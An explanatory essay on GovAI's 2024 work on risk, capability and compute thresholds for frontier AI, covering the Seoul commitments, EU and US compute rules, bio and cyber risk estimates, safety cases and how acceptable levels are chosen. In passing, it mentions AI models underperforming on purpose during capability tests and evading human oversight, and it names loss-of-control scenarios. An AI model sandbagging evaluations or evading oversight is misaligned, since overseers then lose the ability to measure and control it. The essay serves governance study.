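# GovAI's 2024 research on risk thresholds for frontier AI

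## The question GovAI took up and the three kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and shipping have long used such limits. In 2024 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked whether companies that build frontier AI should have them too. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. At the time, these included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

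Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung published their main paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, in June 2024. It starts from the observation that much of the danger could come from a few high-stakes decisions, in which a company chooses whether to start a large training run or release a model. Whoever makes such a decision accepts some risk, whether or not they put a number on it. For example, a company might release a system and so accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. As far as the authors could tell, no company had a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest they found was a 2018 pledge by Google to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, which they call a very vague threshold.

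Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded GovAI in 2018 inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Leonie Koessler trained in law and worked for the German government before joining, according to her GovAI profile. Jonas Schuett, who now publishes as Jonas Freund, has a doctorate in law and leads GovAI's risk management team. Markus Anderljung was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office and, according to GovAI, later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Their backgrounds in law and government show in the paper, which contains no new estimates of AI risk and draws mostly on the rules of other dangerous industries.

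### The Seoul summit

The question arose from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, where companies and governments promised thresholds without settling what a threshold should measure. On the first day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations.

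Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework, a policy for keeping severe risks from its frontier AI at an acceptable level, before the next summit in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, lists what a company had to do:

- State thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
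- Say how it will keep risks within those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one.
- In the extreme case, where no mitigation can keep risk below the threshold, not develop or deploy the model at all.

The last promise is only as strict as the threshold behind it, and the text lets companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. It should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, but one signatory could still set its threshold at a certain capability and another at a certain probability of mass casualties. Both would comply, and an outsider could not tell which of them tolerated more risk. The commitments were also voluntary, and companies were to take input from their home governments only "as appropriate".

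The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted a statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* described this as a first agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". The statement itself, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is more cautious. Ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risk would be severe without mitigation, and they have "the ambition" of developing proposals before the French summit. They gave no figures. Their examples of severe risk were things a model might be able to do, such as evade human oversight or help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

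Like the ministers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind defined their limits by what a model can do, in frameworks they had already published. Koessler and colleagues objected that nobody could tell whether such limits kept risk at an acceptable level, because nobody had said what that level was.

### Risk and the three thresholds

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Some recent standards also count good outcomes as part of risk, but they exclude these because they see benefits as relevant to choosing how much risk to accept. They also exclude a company's own legal, financial and reputational exposure, and consider only harm to individuals, groups and society.

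A risk threshold has to mention both likelihood and severity. The paper gives a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, with X and Y left unspecified. For an example with actual values, it cites US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Severity can be expressed as deaths, injuries or financial loss, or as an event such as a successful cyberattack. Likelihood and severity can each be given as exact figures, ranges or plain words ("only proceed if risk is deemed low"), though regulators seem very rarely to use words alone. A single pair of values is enough to make a threshold, but regulators more often set several, at least for fatalities, so that each size of accident has its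 own maximum likelihood.

A capability threshold is a model ability, defined in advance, that makes additional safety measures necessary, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Companies look for such abilities with model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. If a model reaches the threshold, work may go ahead only with adequate safety measures. This is also a rule about acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify a likelihood or amount of harm. Labels do not always follow this distinction. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework used the phrase "risk thresholds" for limits that it defined by capabilities.

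A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny. GovAI's fullest treatment is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which counts the total number of operations performed over the whole main training run. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so a run of 10^25 operations would occupy roughly 53,000 A100s for a week. Heim and Koessler estimate that this computation would cost about $7 million, though they admit that their assumptions about rental costs are optimistic.

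| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations performed in training | What the model can do | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| Purpose | First filter: which models deserve a closer look | Main trigger for additional safety measures | Ideal test of whether more safety measures are necessary, but still immature |
| Earliest reliable measurement | Before training starts | During and after training | None yet; estimates lean on modelling and expert judgement |
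| Chief weakness | Very crude guide to risk | Leaves out who uses the model and how well society can cope | Depends on unreliable estimates |

### From computation to harm

Compute matters to a regulator only because it gives some indication of a model's capabilities, which in turn give some indication of risk. Heim and Koessler trace the connection from compute to risk in three steps, each of which holds only loosely.

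The first runs from compute to loss, the measure of a model's prediction error. The evidence for it is good. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and these relationships are called scaling laws. But they hold for a given training method. Better algorithms need less compute for the same result, so over time a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model.

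The relationship between loss and capabilities is less regular. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly even though loss improves smoothly. Developers can also enhance a model after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can add as much capability as multiplying training compute by five to twenty.

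The link from capabilities to risk matters most for GovAI's argument. The same knowledge of chemistry that helps a scientist design a medicine might help a terrorist design a toxin, so a model's abilities are a source of danger. How much danger depends on facts that no test of the model can reveal: how many people want to do harm with it, whether they are competent and can get access, whether the institutions they target can withstand an attack, and whether defenders gain more from the same technology than attackers. If a model's score on a test of biological knowledge stays the same for two years while the number of capable malicious actors doubles, the risk rises even though the capability has not changed. The risk could also fall if society strengthened its defences in the meantime.

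Training compute, model capabilities and risk are progressively more relevant to regulators and companies, but also progressively harder to measure. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans for the run, and a cloud provider can verify the figure without seeing the model's design. Evaluating capabilities takes far more effort, and a model's failure on a test does not prove that it lacks the ability, because small changes in wording can alter its answers and it may underperform on purpose. Estimating risk requires all of that plus judgements about attackers and defences. Heim and Koessler sensibly conclude that a crude measure should trigger requirements that are easy to meet and reverse, while burdensome, definitive requirements should wait for a better measure.

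### Compute thresholds in law

Of the three kinds, only compute thresholds had entered legislation when GovAI's researchers wrote. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

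The European threshold was a tenth of the general American one. As of July 2024, a handful of models had probably passed the European threshold, while no developer had officially reported a model above the American one. Heim and Koessler thought that both governments were using compute more or less as they should, as a first filter to decide which models to examine. They argued that the European duty to mitigate risks was compatible with this role, because codes of practice can tie particular mitigations to evaluation results, and a provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model poses none.

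Deciding where to set the threshold is harder, and it has become harder since. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier is soon well below it. They read the Act as targeting a moving frontier, which would require the Commission to keep revising the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities then need less compute. Reasons to raise it include cheaper chips, which bring smaller firms into scope, and any evidence that the models already covered are harmless.

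The Commission can change the threshold by itself, through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it higher, to spare their own firms. By April 2026 there was still no commitment to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. The delay now has consequences for providers because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

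This history partly supports the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. It does less damage to the position of Heim and Koessler, who set out to answer her, because they wanted compute to filter which models go on to the next stage, not to settle how dangerous a model is. A filter that lets too many models through wastes effort. A more serious failure would be a dangerous model that needed so little compute that it never reached the next stage, which they concede could happen.

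### What the main paper recommends

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first write down how much risk it will accept, in terms of likelihood and severity. The company should then use those limits to help identify which model abilities would make the risk too high without added safety measures, and set its capability thresholds accordingly. It should rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

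The risk threshold comes first in the reasoning but carries less weight in the decision. The authors accept this because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and they would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved. They also urge regulators to start work on risk thresholds, since they think a public authority has a better claim than a company to say how much risk society should bear.

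## How a risk threshold would enter a company's decision

A company can use a risk threshold in its decisions in two ways. It can compare its risk estimate with the threshold each time it is about to train or release a model, which is called direct use. It can also use the threshold indirectly, to help set its capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two.

### Comparing an estimate with a limit

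Using a risk threshold directly to make decisions is normal practice in other dangerous industries. Before a high-stakes decision, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with a limit it has already set. If the estimate is under the limit, the work can go ahead. If it is over, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again, repeating this until the estimate falls below the limit or the company gives up. In the simplest version, the company may choose any measures that reduce the risk enough.

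Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the two, the company must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. The idea comes from a British workplace safety law of 1974. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A plant at one in 100,000 may run, but its operator must make any improvement that is reasonably practicable.

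ALARP requires a company to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, even after it has met the upper limit. Critics say it is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. The vagueness would probably be worse for AI. For example, if a company made its model refuse more biology questions, much of the harm would fall on legitimate scientists, and it is hard to put a monetary value on that.

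Crossing a risk threshold need not stop a project. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company might have to notify its board or its regulator, who might have a veto or have to give permission. It might also have to run an extra round of in-depth evaluations, perhaps with outside evaluators. These milder measures suit a risk estimate that people do not fully trust, because a false alarm then leads only to a meeting or some weeks of testing.

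### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Indirect use has fewer precedents. The closest is in the United States, where nuclear regulators use broad safety goals to judge whether power plants need new safety requirements. An AI company would first set its risk limit, then build a risk model that maps how an AI model's capabilities and other factors could lead to harm. It would use the risk model to look for the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards, and set its capability threshold there. A complete risk model would contain every path to harm, which is not feasible for a general-purpose technology, so the authors suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

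In an invented example, 20 groups each attempt one damaging cyberattack a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^20, or 1.98%. The company decides that its model must not raise this figure by more than 0.5 percentage points.

| Groups | Chance of success per attempt | Yearly chance of at least one success | Rise in percentage points | Within the limit? |
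|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% (no model) | 1.98% | – | – |
| 20 | 0.15% (model A) | 2.96% | 0.98 | No |
| 20 | 0.125% (model B) | 2.47% | 0.49 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.1% (no model) | 5.83% | – | – |
| 60 | 0.125% (model B) | 7.23% | 1.40 | No |

With 20 groups, the company would set its capability threshold just above model B, at the test score it believes corresponds to a success rate of slightly over 0.125%. With 60 groups, model B far exceeds the risk limit, and the highest tolerable success rate falls to about 0.109%. The larger number of groups reduces the help a model may give attackers by about two-thirds, although neither the model nor the risk limit has changed.

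The capability threshold depends on the number of attackers, which nobody knows well. Intelligence agencies may have some idea, but companies mostly do not. The model could also increase this number if it makes attacks easier and so attracts new attackers.

Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies doing this kind of modelling mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave little thought to how likely that was. They warn that this can make capability thresholds too strict, since other factors may prevent the harm. As the example shows, it can also make them too lax if there are more attackers than the company imagined.

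### The arguments for and against

The paper offers five arguments for risk thresholds. The main one is that a limit on deaths or economic damage addresses what society cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. Second, a company that measures cyber and biological risks in the same units can hold both to the same standard, while capability thresholds set separately may tolerate far more risk in one area than in the other. The authors concede that risk estimates would bring this benefit even without a limit. Third, a limit requires the company to act on its estimates. Fourth, because the company sets the limit in advance, it cannot see an estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Fifth, a risk threshold leaves the choice of safety measures open, so a regulator can impose one without writing today's immature methods into law, and companies have a reason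 to look for better and cheaper methods.

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement, and rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. The authors reply that methods can improve and that companies and regulators can collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, but they do not claim that this solves the problem now.

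Another objection is that people can use AI models, like electricity, in countless ways, so the company that supplies them can neither foresee all the consequences nor be responsible for preventing them. The reply is that courts already deal with this problem, because the law does not hold people liable for everything they cause. A regulator would likewise specify which harms count. The authors think the case for including a harm is strongest when a single event could be very damaging and no downstream developer could be held to account. This criterion suits a biological attack, but it leaves out much of the slow, diffuse harm that other critics of AI worry about.

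Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and uncertain methods make this easy to hide. Koessler and colleagues respond that regulators can check the estimates or set rules for how companies make them. For example, a company might have to use outside assessors, or break an attack into stages and ask a different person to estimate the probability of each. Splitting the work makes it harder for one person to manipulate the overall estimate, but it does not remove a bias that the assessors share. If five assessors each lower their estimate by a fifth, the overall probability, found by multiplying the five estimates, falls by about two-thirds.

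People disagree about how much risk is acceptable because they value human lives, future generations and the environment differently. The authors reply that companies already decide this in practice whenever they release a model, and that the difficulty of the question is a reason to start working on it early.

### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues conclude that for now a risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it. If the threshold alone determined the decision, a risk estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten could block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. In direct use, the company would compare the estimate with the threshold but also consider other factors, such as its capability thresholds, its legal exposure and whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. In indirect use, the company would also rely on expert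 judgement and engineering principles such as redundancy to set its capability thresholds.

Giving the estimate less weight helps with honest errors, but it helps less when a company wants a low number. Under the paper's proposal, a company may keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax if the capability brings substantial benefits or if there are good reasons to think the estimates unreliable. At present, there are nearly always good reasons to think them unreliable. A company could therefore dismiss an unwelcome estimate and rely on a welcome one, which would greatly weaken the argument that setting limits in advance prevents convenient reasoning. In the invented example, the company could get a low number without dismissing any estimate, by assuming 20 groups instead of 60, and few people outside government could show that it was wrong.

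How much a risk threshold constrains a company depends on who sees the risk estimate and what they can do about it. A board that hears about a breach may share the company's commercial interests, but a regulator whose permission the company needs is a real check because it can reject the company's assumptions as well as its conclusion. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* acknowledges that regulators may have to produce their own risk estimates.

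### How a regulator could check

GovAI's researchers developed this part of the proposal in two other papers. One of them, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), proposes that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

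Their sketch of a safety case begins with a risk threshold, which defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The company then argues that the system lacks the capabilities to cause such an event, and supports this with test results, expert advice on where the dangerous level of capability lies, and reports from outside testers. The company must show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following it keeps risk acceptable. In the invented example, the company would have to defend the figure of 20 groups in writing.

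A regulator could use safety cases more or less strictly. It could collect them for information only, and gain experience in reading them. It could require developers to get its approval of a safety case before they release a model, as regulators do before they license nuclear plants and railways. Or it could review a safety case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

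In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider how specific the law behind such a review should be. A principle might require frontier AI to be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe a particular test. They recommend starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, urgently building up regulators' capacity, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements.

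A risk threshold fits this approach because it specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and a regulator needs both to challenge a risk estimate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing a safety case takes subjective judgement, that inadequate ones might pass, and that a regulator could come to rely on the industry for its knowledge. Until the regulator builds its capacity, a company with a motive to underestimate risk would face little more resistance than it does under self-regulation.

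There is also some doubt about safety cases themselves. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence of this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI safety cases for paying too little attention to their role in reducing hazards throughout a system's life. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) question whether safety cases suit a fast-changing technology, since they are less useful when risks are numerous or ill-defined.

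### Risk estimation in 2025 and 2026

Since the main paper appeared, researchers have produced the kind of estimate it said was missing. The most direct attempt, also from GovAI, is Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which starts from capability thresholds and estimates how much risk they imply. In its main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them draw up attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory.

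The risk model has six parameters, including how many people have the relevant training, what share could succeed in the laboratory, what share would try, and how many would die in an epidemic. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimates of the yearly chance went from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read a draft with his reasoning, which may have biased their answers towards his. A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), collected forecasts from people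 who had not seen his figures. Righetti reports that its results roughly matched his for a more severe scenario.

Suppose a regulator applied the invented limit of 0.5 percentage points to these results. Righetti's central estimate is a rise of about 0.9 points, which would breach it. The reviewers' medians imply a rise of 0.5 points, exactly at the limit. People who broadly agree about the risk could therefore disagree about whether a company may proceed. In the model, expected deaths depend on how many people try to cause an epidemic as well as on AI capability. If AI raises the graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of them also tries to cause an epidemic each year, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Righetti lists the share of people who would try as one of the parameters with the weakest evidence.

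Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, have since tested the link between AI and practical skill in a laboratory trial (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

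The result is reassuring about those models, but less so than it first appears. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI would have raised the completion rate by about 11 percentage points at the top of the statistical range for the main result, so the trial does not quite rule out an effect as large as the one in Righetti's scenario. The models are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

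The trial also allowed a rare check on expert forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish, which was about five times too high for the AI group and twice too high for the internet group. These forecasts exaggerated the danger, but they show that any risk model that relies on expert judgement can be wrong. Computer-based tests can mislead too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such tests from about 5% to over 17%. A company that used this result in its risk model would get a much higher risk estimate than one that used the laboratory trial.

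For cyberattacks, the fullest attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The paper presents nine risk models. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The invented example has the same structure but leaves out the damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage.

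Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed their differences and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers also used AI models to simulate experts so that they could cover all nine scenarios. The simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the human ones did, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could perform. That should worry anyone who hopes to automate the process, given the incentive to estimate low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree.

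Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on which methods are state of the art, even though the EU's code of practice requires companies to use them. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as engineers can for a reactor. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can give a false sense of precision. They found that companies still relied on capability thresholds, often without the safety margin that the EU code requires for errors and surprises. When estimates are this uncertain, the margin can decide the outcome. If a company's limit lies between Righetti's central estimate of 1% a year and the top of his range, 13%, its decision will depend on which figure it uses.

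## How to choose the acceptable level, and who should choose it

A limit of one in a million can be strict or lax, depending on what it covers. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies and regulators to settle the scope of a risk threshold before its level. That means specifying the type of harm, the time period, the territory, the kind of causation and the baseline.

### What a limit must specify

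The type of harm matters because a limit that covers fewer scenarios covers less of the total risk, and so should be stricter. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to limit commercial rocket launches to 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast waves. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the FAA replaced these with a single limit of 100 expected casualties per million launches for all three hazards together. The total hardly changed, since the old limits added up to 90 per million, but an operator can now offset a high risk from debris with a low risk from toxic release. A combined limit for AI would likewise let a company offset a high biological risk with a low cyber risk.

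The FAA also rounds to one significant figure, so a launch with a risk of 149 in a million still passes. ACTA, a company that commented on the draft, objected that this put the limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the difference was meaningless, because two methods it considered equally valid had given failure probabilities about 40% apart for one SpaceX mission. AI risk estimates are far less certain. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic spans a factor of almost 90. By the FAA's reasoning, nobody should state an AI risk limit more precisely than to the nearest power of ten.

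Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, and the choice of unit can matter more than the number. If a regulator applied aviation's limit of one in a billion to each conversation with an AI model, a model that held a billion conversations a day could cause one disaster a day on average and stay within the limit. Koessler and colleagues think a period of 12 months might suit companies' business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year limit could miss that risk.

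Deciding which territory a limit should cover is simpler. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. AI companies serve users worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any country, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that an AI limit may need to cover harm anywhere.

The weakest causal requirement a limit can set is that the harm would not have happened without the model, which lawyers call the but-for test. That test alone would include countless cases where the model played a small part, so the authors suggest counting only harm that comes directly from developing, deploying or using AI. Such a limit would cover a criminal's cyberattack but not the harm to workers displaced by AI. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, had recommended a similar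 list of choices to the US standards agency a month earlier.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the main paper favors limiting marginal risk, the risk that an AI system adds to a stated baseline. This does not work for every danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without language models as its baseline and notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline.

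The increase should be stated in absolute terms, because a percentage doesn't show the size of the baseline. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If, to use invented figures, heart attacks killed a million people and shark attacks killed ten, a 5% rise would mean 50,000 more deaths from heart attacks and 0.5 more from shark attacks.

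Deciding what to measure the increase from is harder. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines, including human performance, the models available in some earlier year and the company's previous model. Some companies also compare themselves with competitors. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI.

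There is a reasonable case for considering what other models already make possible, because withholding a new model prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The but-for test also supports this. But the main paper warns that if every company counts its competitors' expected systems, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that would raise the yearly chance of a major attack by two percentage points, but the second model released would add no further risk. The limit on added risk is 0.5 points. Each model would far exceed that limit compared with a world that had neither. But if each company includes the other's expected model in its baseline, both calculate a marginal risk of zero. Both release their models, and the risk rises by two points without either company breaching its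 limit.

The same thing can happen gradually. If each new model adds 0.4 points over the last, ten releases add four points and every one of them passes. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. This would happen if each release could increase risk by a fixed percentage. If each could add a fixed number of points, risk would grow steadily instead, but still without a ceiling.

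European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new ones to be at least as safe overall, so risk can only stay level or fall. Marginal risk thresholds for AI allow each new system to add some risk, so they need a fixed baseline. Under a fixed baseline, however, several companies must share one allowance for added risk, and no company can decide alone how to divide it.

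### Three ways to find a level

Regulators in other industries have chosen acceptable levels of risk in three main ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most seem to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries. A few systematically weighed costs against benefits.

The FAA copied its rocket limit from the US Air Force, which had conducted over 5,000 launches under older limits before deciding in 2010 that it could safely allow 100 expected casualties per million launches. NASA adopted the same figure that year, and the FAA followed in 2016. Blue Origin asked for a limit ten times higher, but the FAA said there were too few casualty-free launches at higher risk to justify it. The Air Force's record is also limited evidence for the new limit, because a record without casualties was likely under either the old limits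 or the new one. If all 5,000 launches had run at the old limits for all three hazards, the expected total would have been 0.45 casualties, compared with 0.5 at the new limit.

Because regulators have copied one another, many cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million per year. But the limits Koessler and colleagues collected for large accidents differ enormously.

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit |
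|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10^-9 per flight-hour |
| US commercial rocket launches | Expected casualties among the public | 10^-4 per launch |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Acceptable at 10^-6 per year, unacceptable at 10^-4 |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Acceptable at 10^-11 per year, unacceptable at 10^-9 |

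The acceptable odds of a 1,000-death accident are 100,000 times higher under the British rule than under the Swiss one. Some of the gap may arise because the two rules cover different activities. Still, anyone who borrows a limit for AI can choose from a very wide range. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, one in ten million per year, is ten times stricter than the British acceptable level but 100 times laxer than the level the Swiss rule treats as unacceptable.

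The choice of acceptable level might not matter for the existing estimates of AI risk. Righetti's central estimate is that AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.9 percentage points, which is 90 times the level that the British rule treats as unacceptable. The comparison is rough, because his estimate covers the whole world and assumes no new safeguards, while the British limit covers one activity in one country. But if he is even roughly right, meeting a borrowed limit would require safeguards that cut the risk about a hundredfold.

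Cost-benefit analysis doesn't require a comparable industry, and the main paper suggests it may be necessary for AI because AI's benefits may have no equal elsewhere. Its best precedent is in shipping, where regulators used airline revenue to estimate aviation's benefit to society per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may not reflect fundamental scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty. They mention an alternative from climate policy that evaluates each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate, but it is largely untested for frontier AI.

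### The value judgements behind the number

Whichever method a regulator uses, three choices remain that no data can settle.

Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk has to weigh harms against benefits. Greater benefits justify a higher limit, but they have to decide, for example, how much disinformation to accept in exchange for scientific progress. They also have to decide whether it matters who bears the risk. Limits on likelihood and severity tend to favour total welfare over individual rights, although regulators can correct for this. For instance, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

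Koessler and colleagues say that the choice of risk limit should take benefits into account. They also let a company cite benefits as a reason to keep a lax capability threshold, but if the limit already reflects those benefits, the company counts them twice.

Regulators also have to decide how much the cost of safety measures should matter. They can raise the risk limit to account for that cost, or keep the limit fixed and apply the ALARP principle to risks below it. The second approach protects the public better, because the expense of safeguards can then never justify accepting an intolerable risk.

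Finally, someone has to decide how cautious to be when the estimates may be wrong. "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" favours a larger margin of safety where harm is graver and harder to reverse.

The Dutch nuclear industry uses a formula that sets stricter limits for larger accidents. The yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people must not exceed 10^-5/N². The limit is therefore 10^-5 for 10 deaths, 10^-7 for 100 deaths, and 10^-9 for 1,000 deaths. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so the permitted number of expected deaths falls tenfold. If the formula divided by N instead of N², the permitted number of expected deaths would stay the same, and one accident with 1,000 deaths would count as no worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each. The paper calls the fall in permitted probability exponential, but it is an inverse-square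 relationship.

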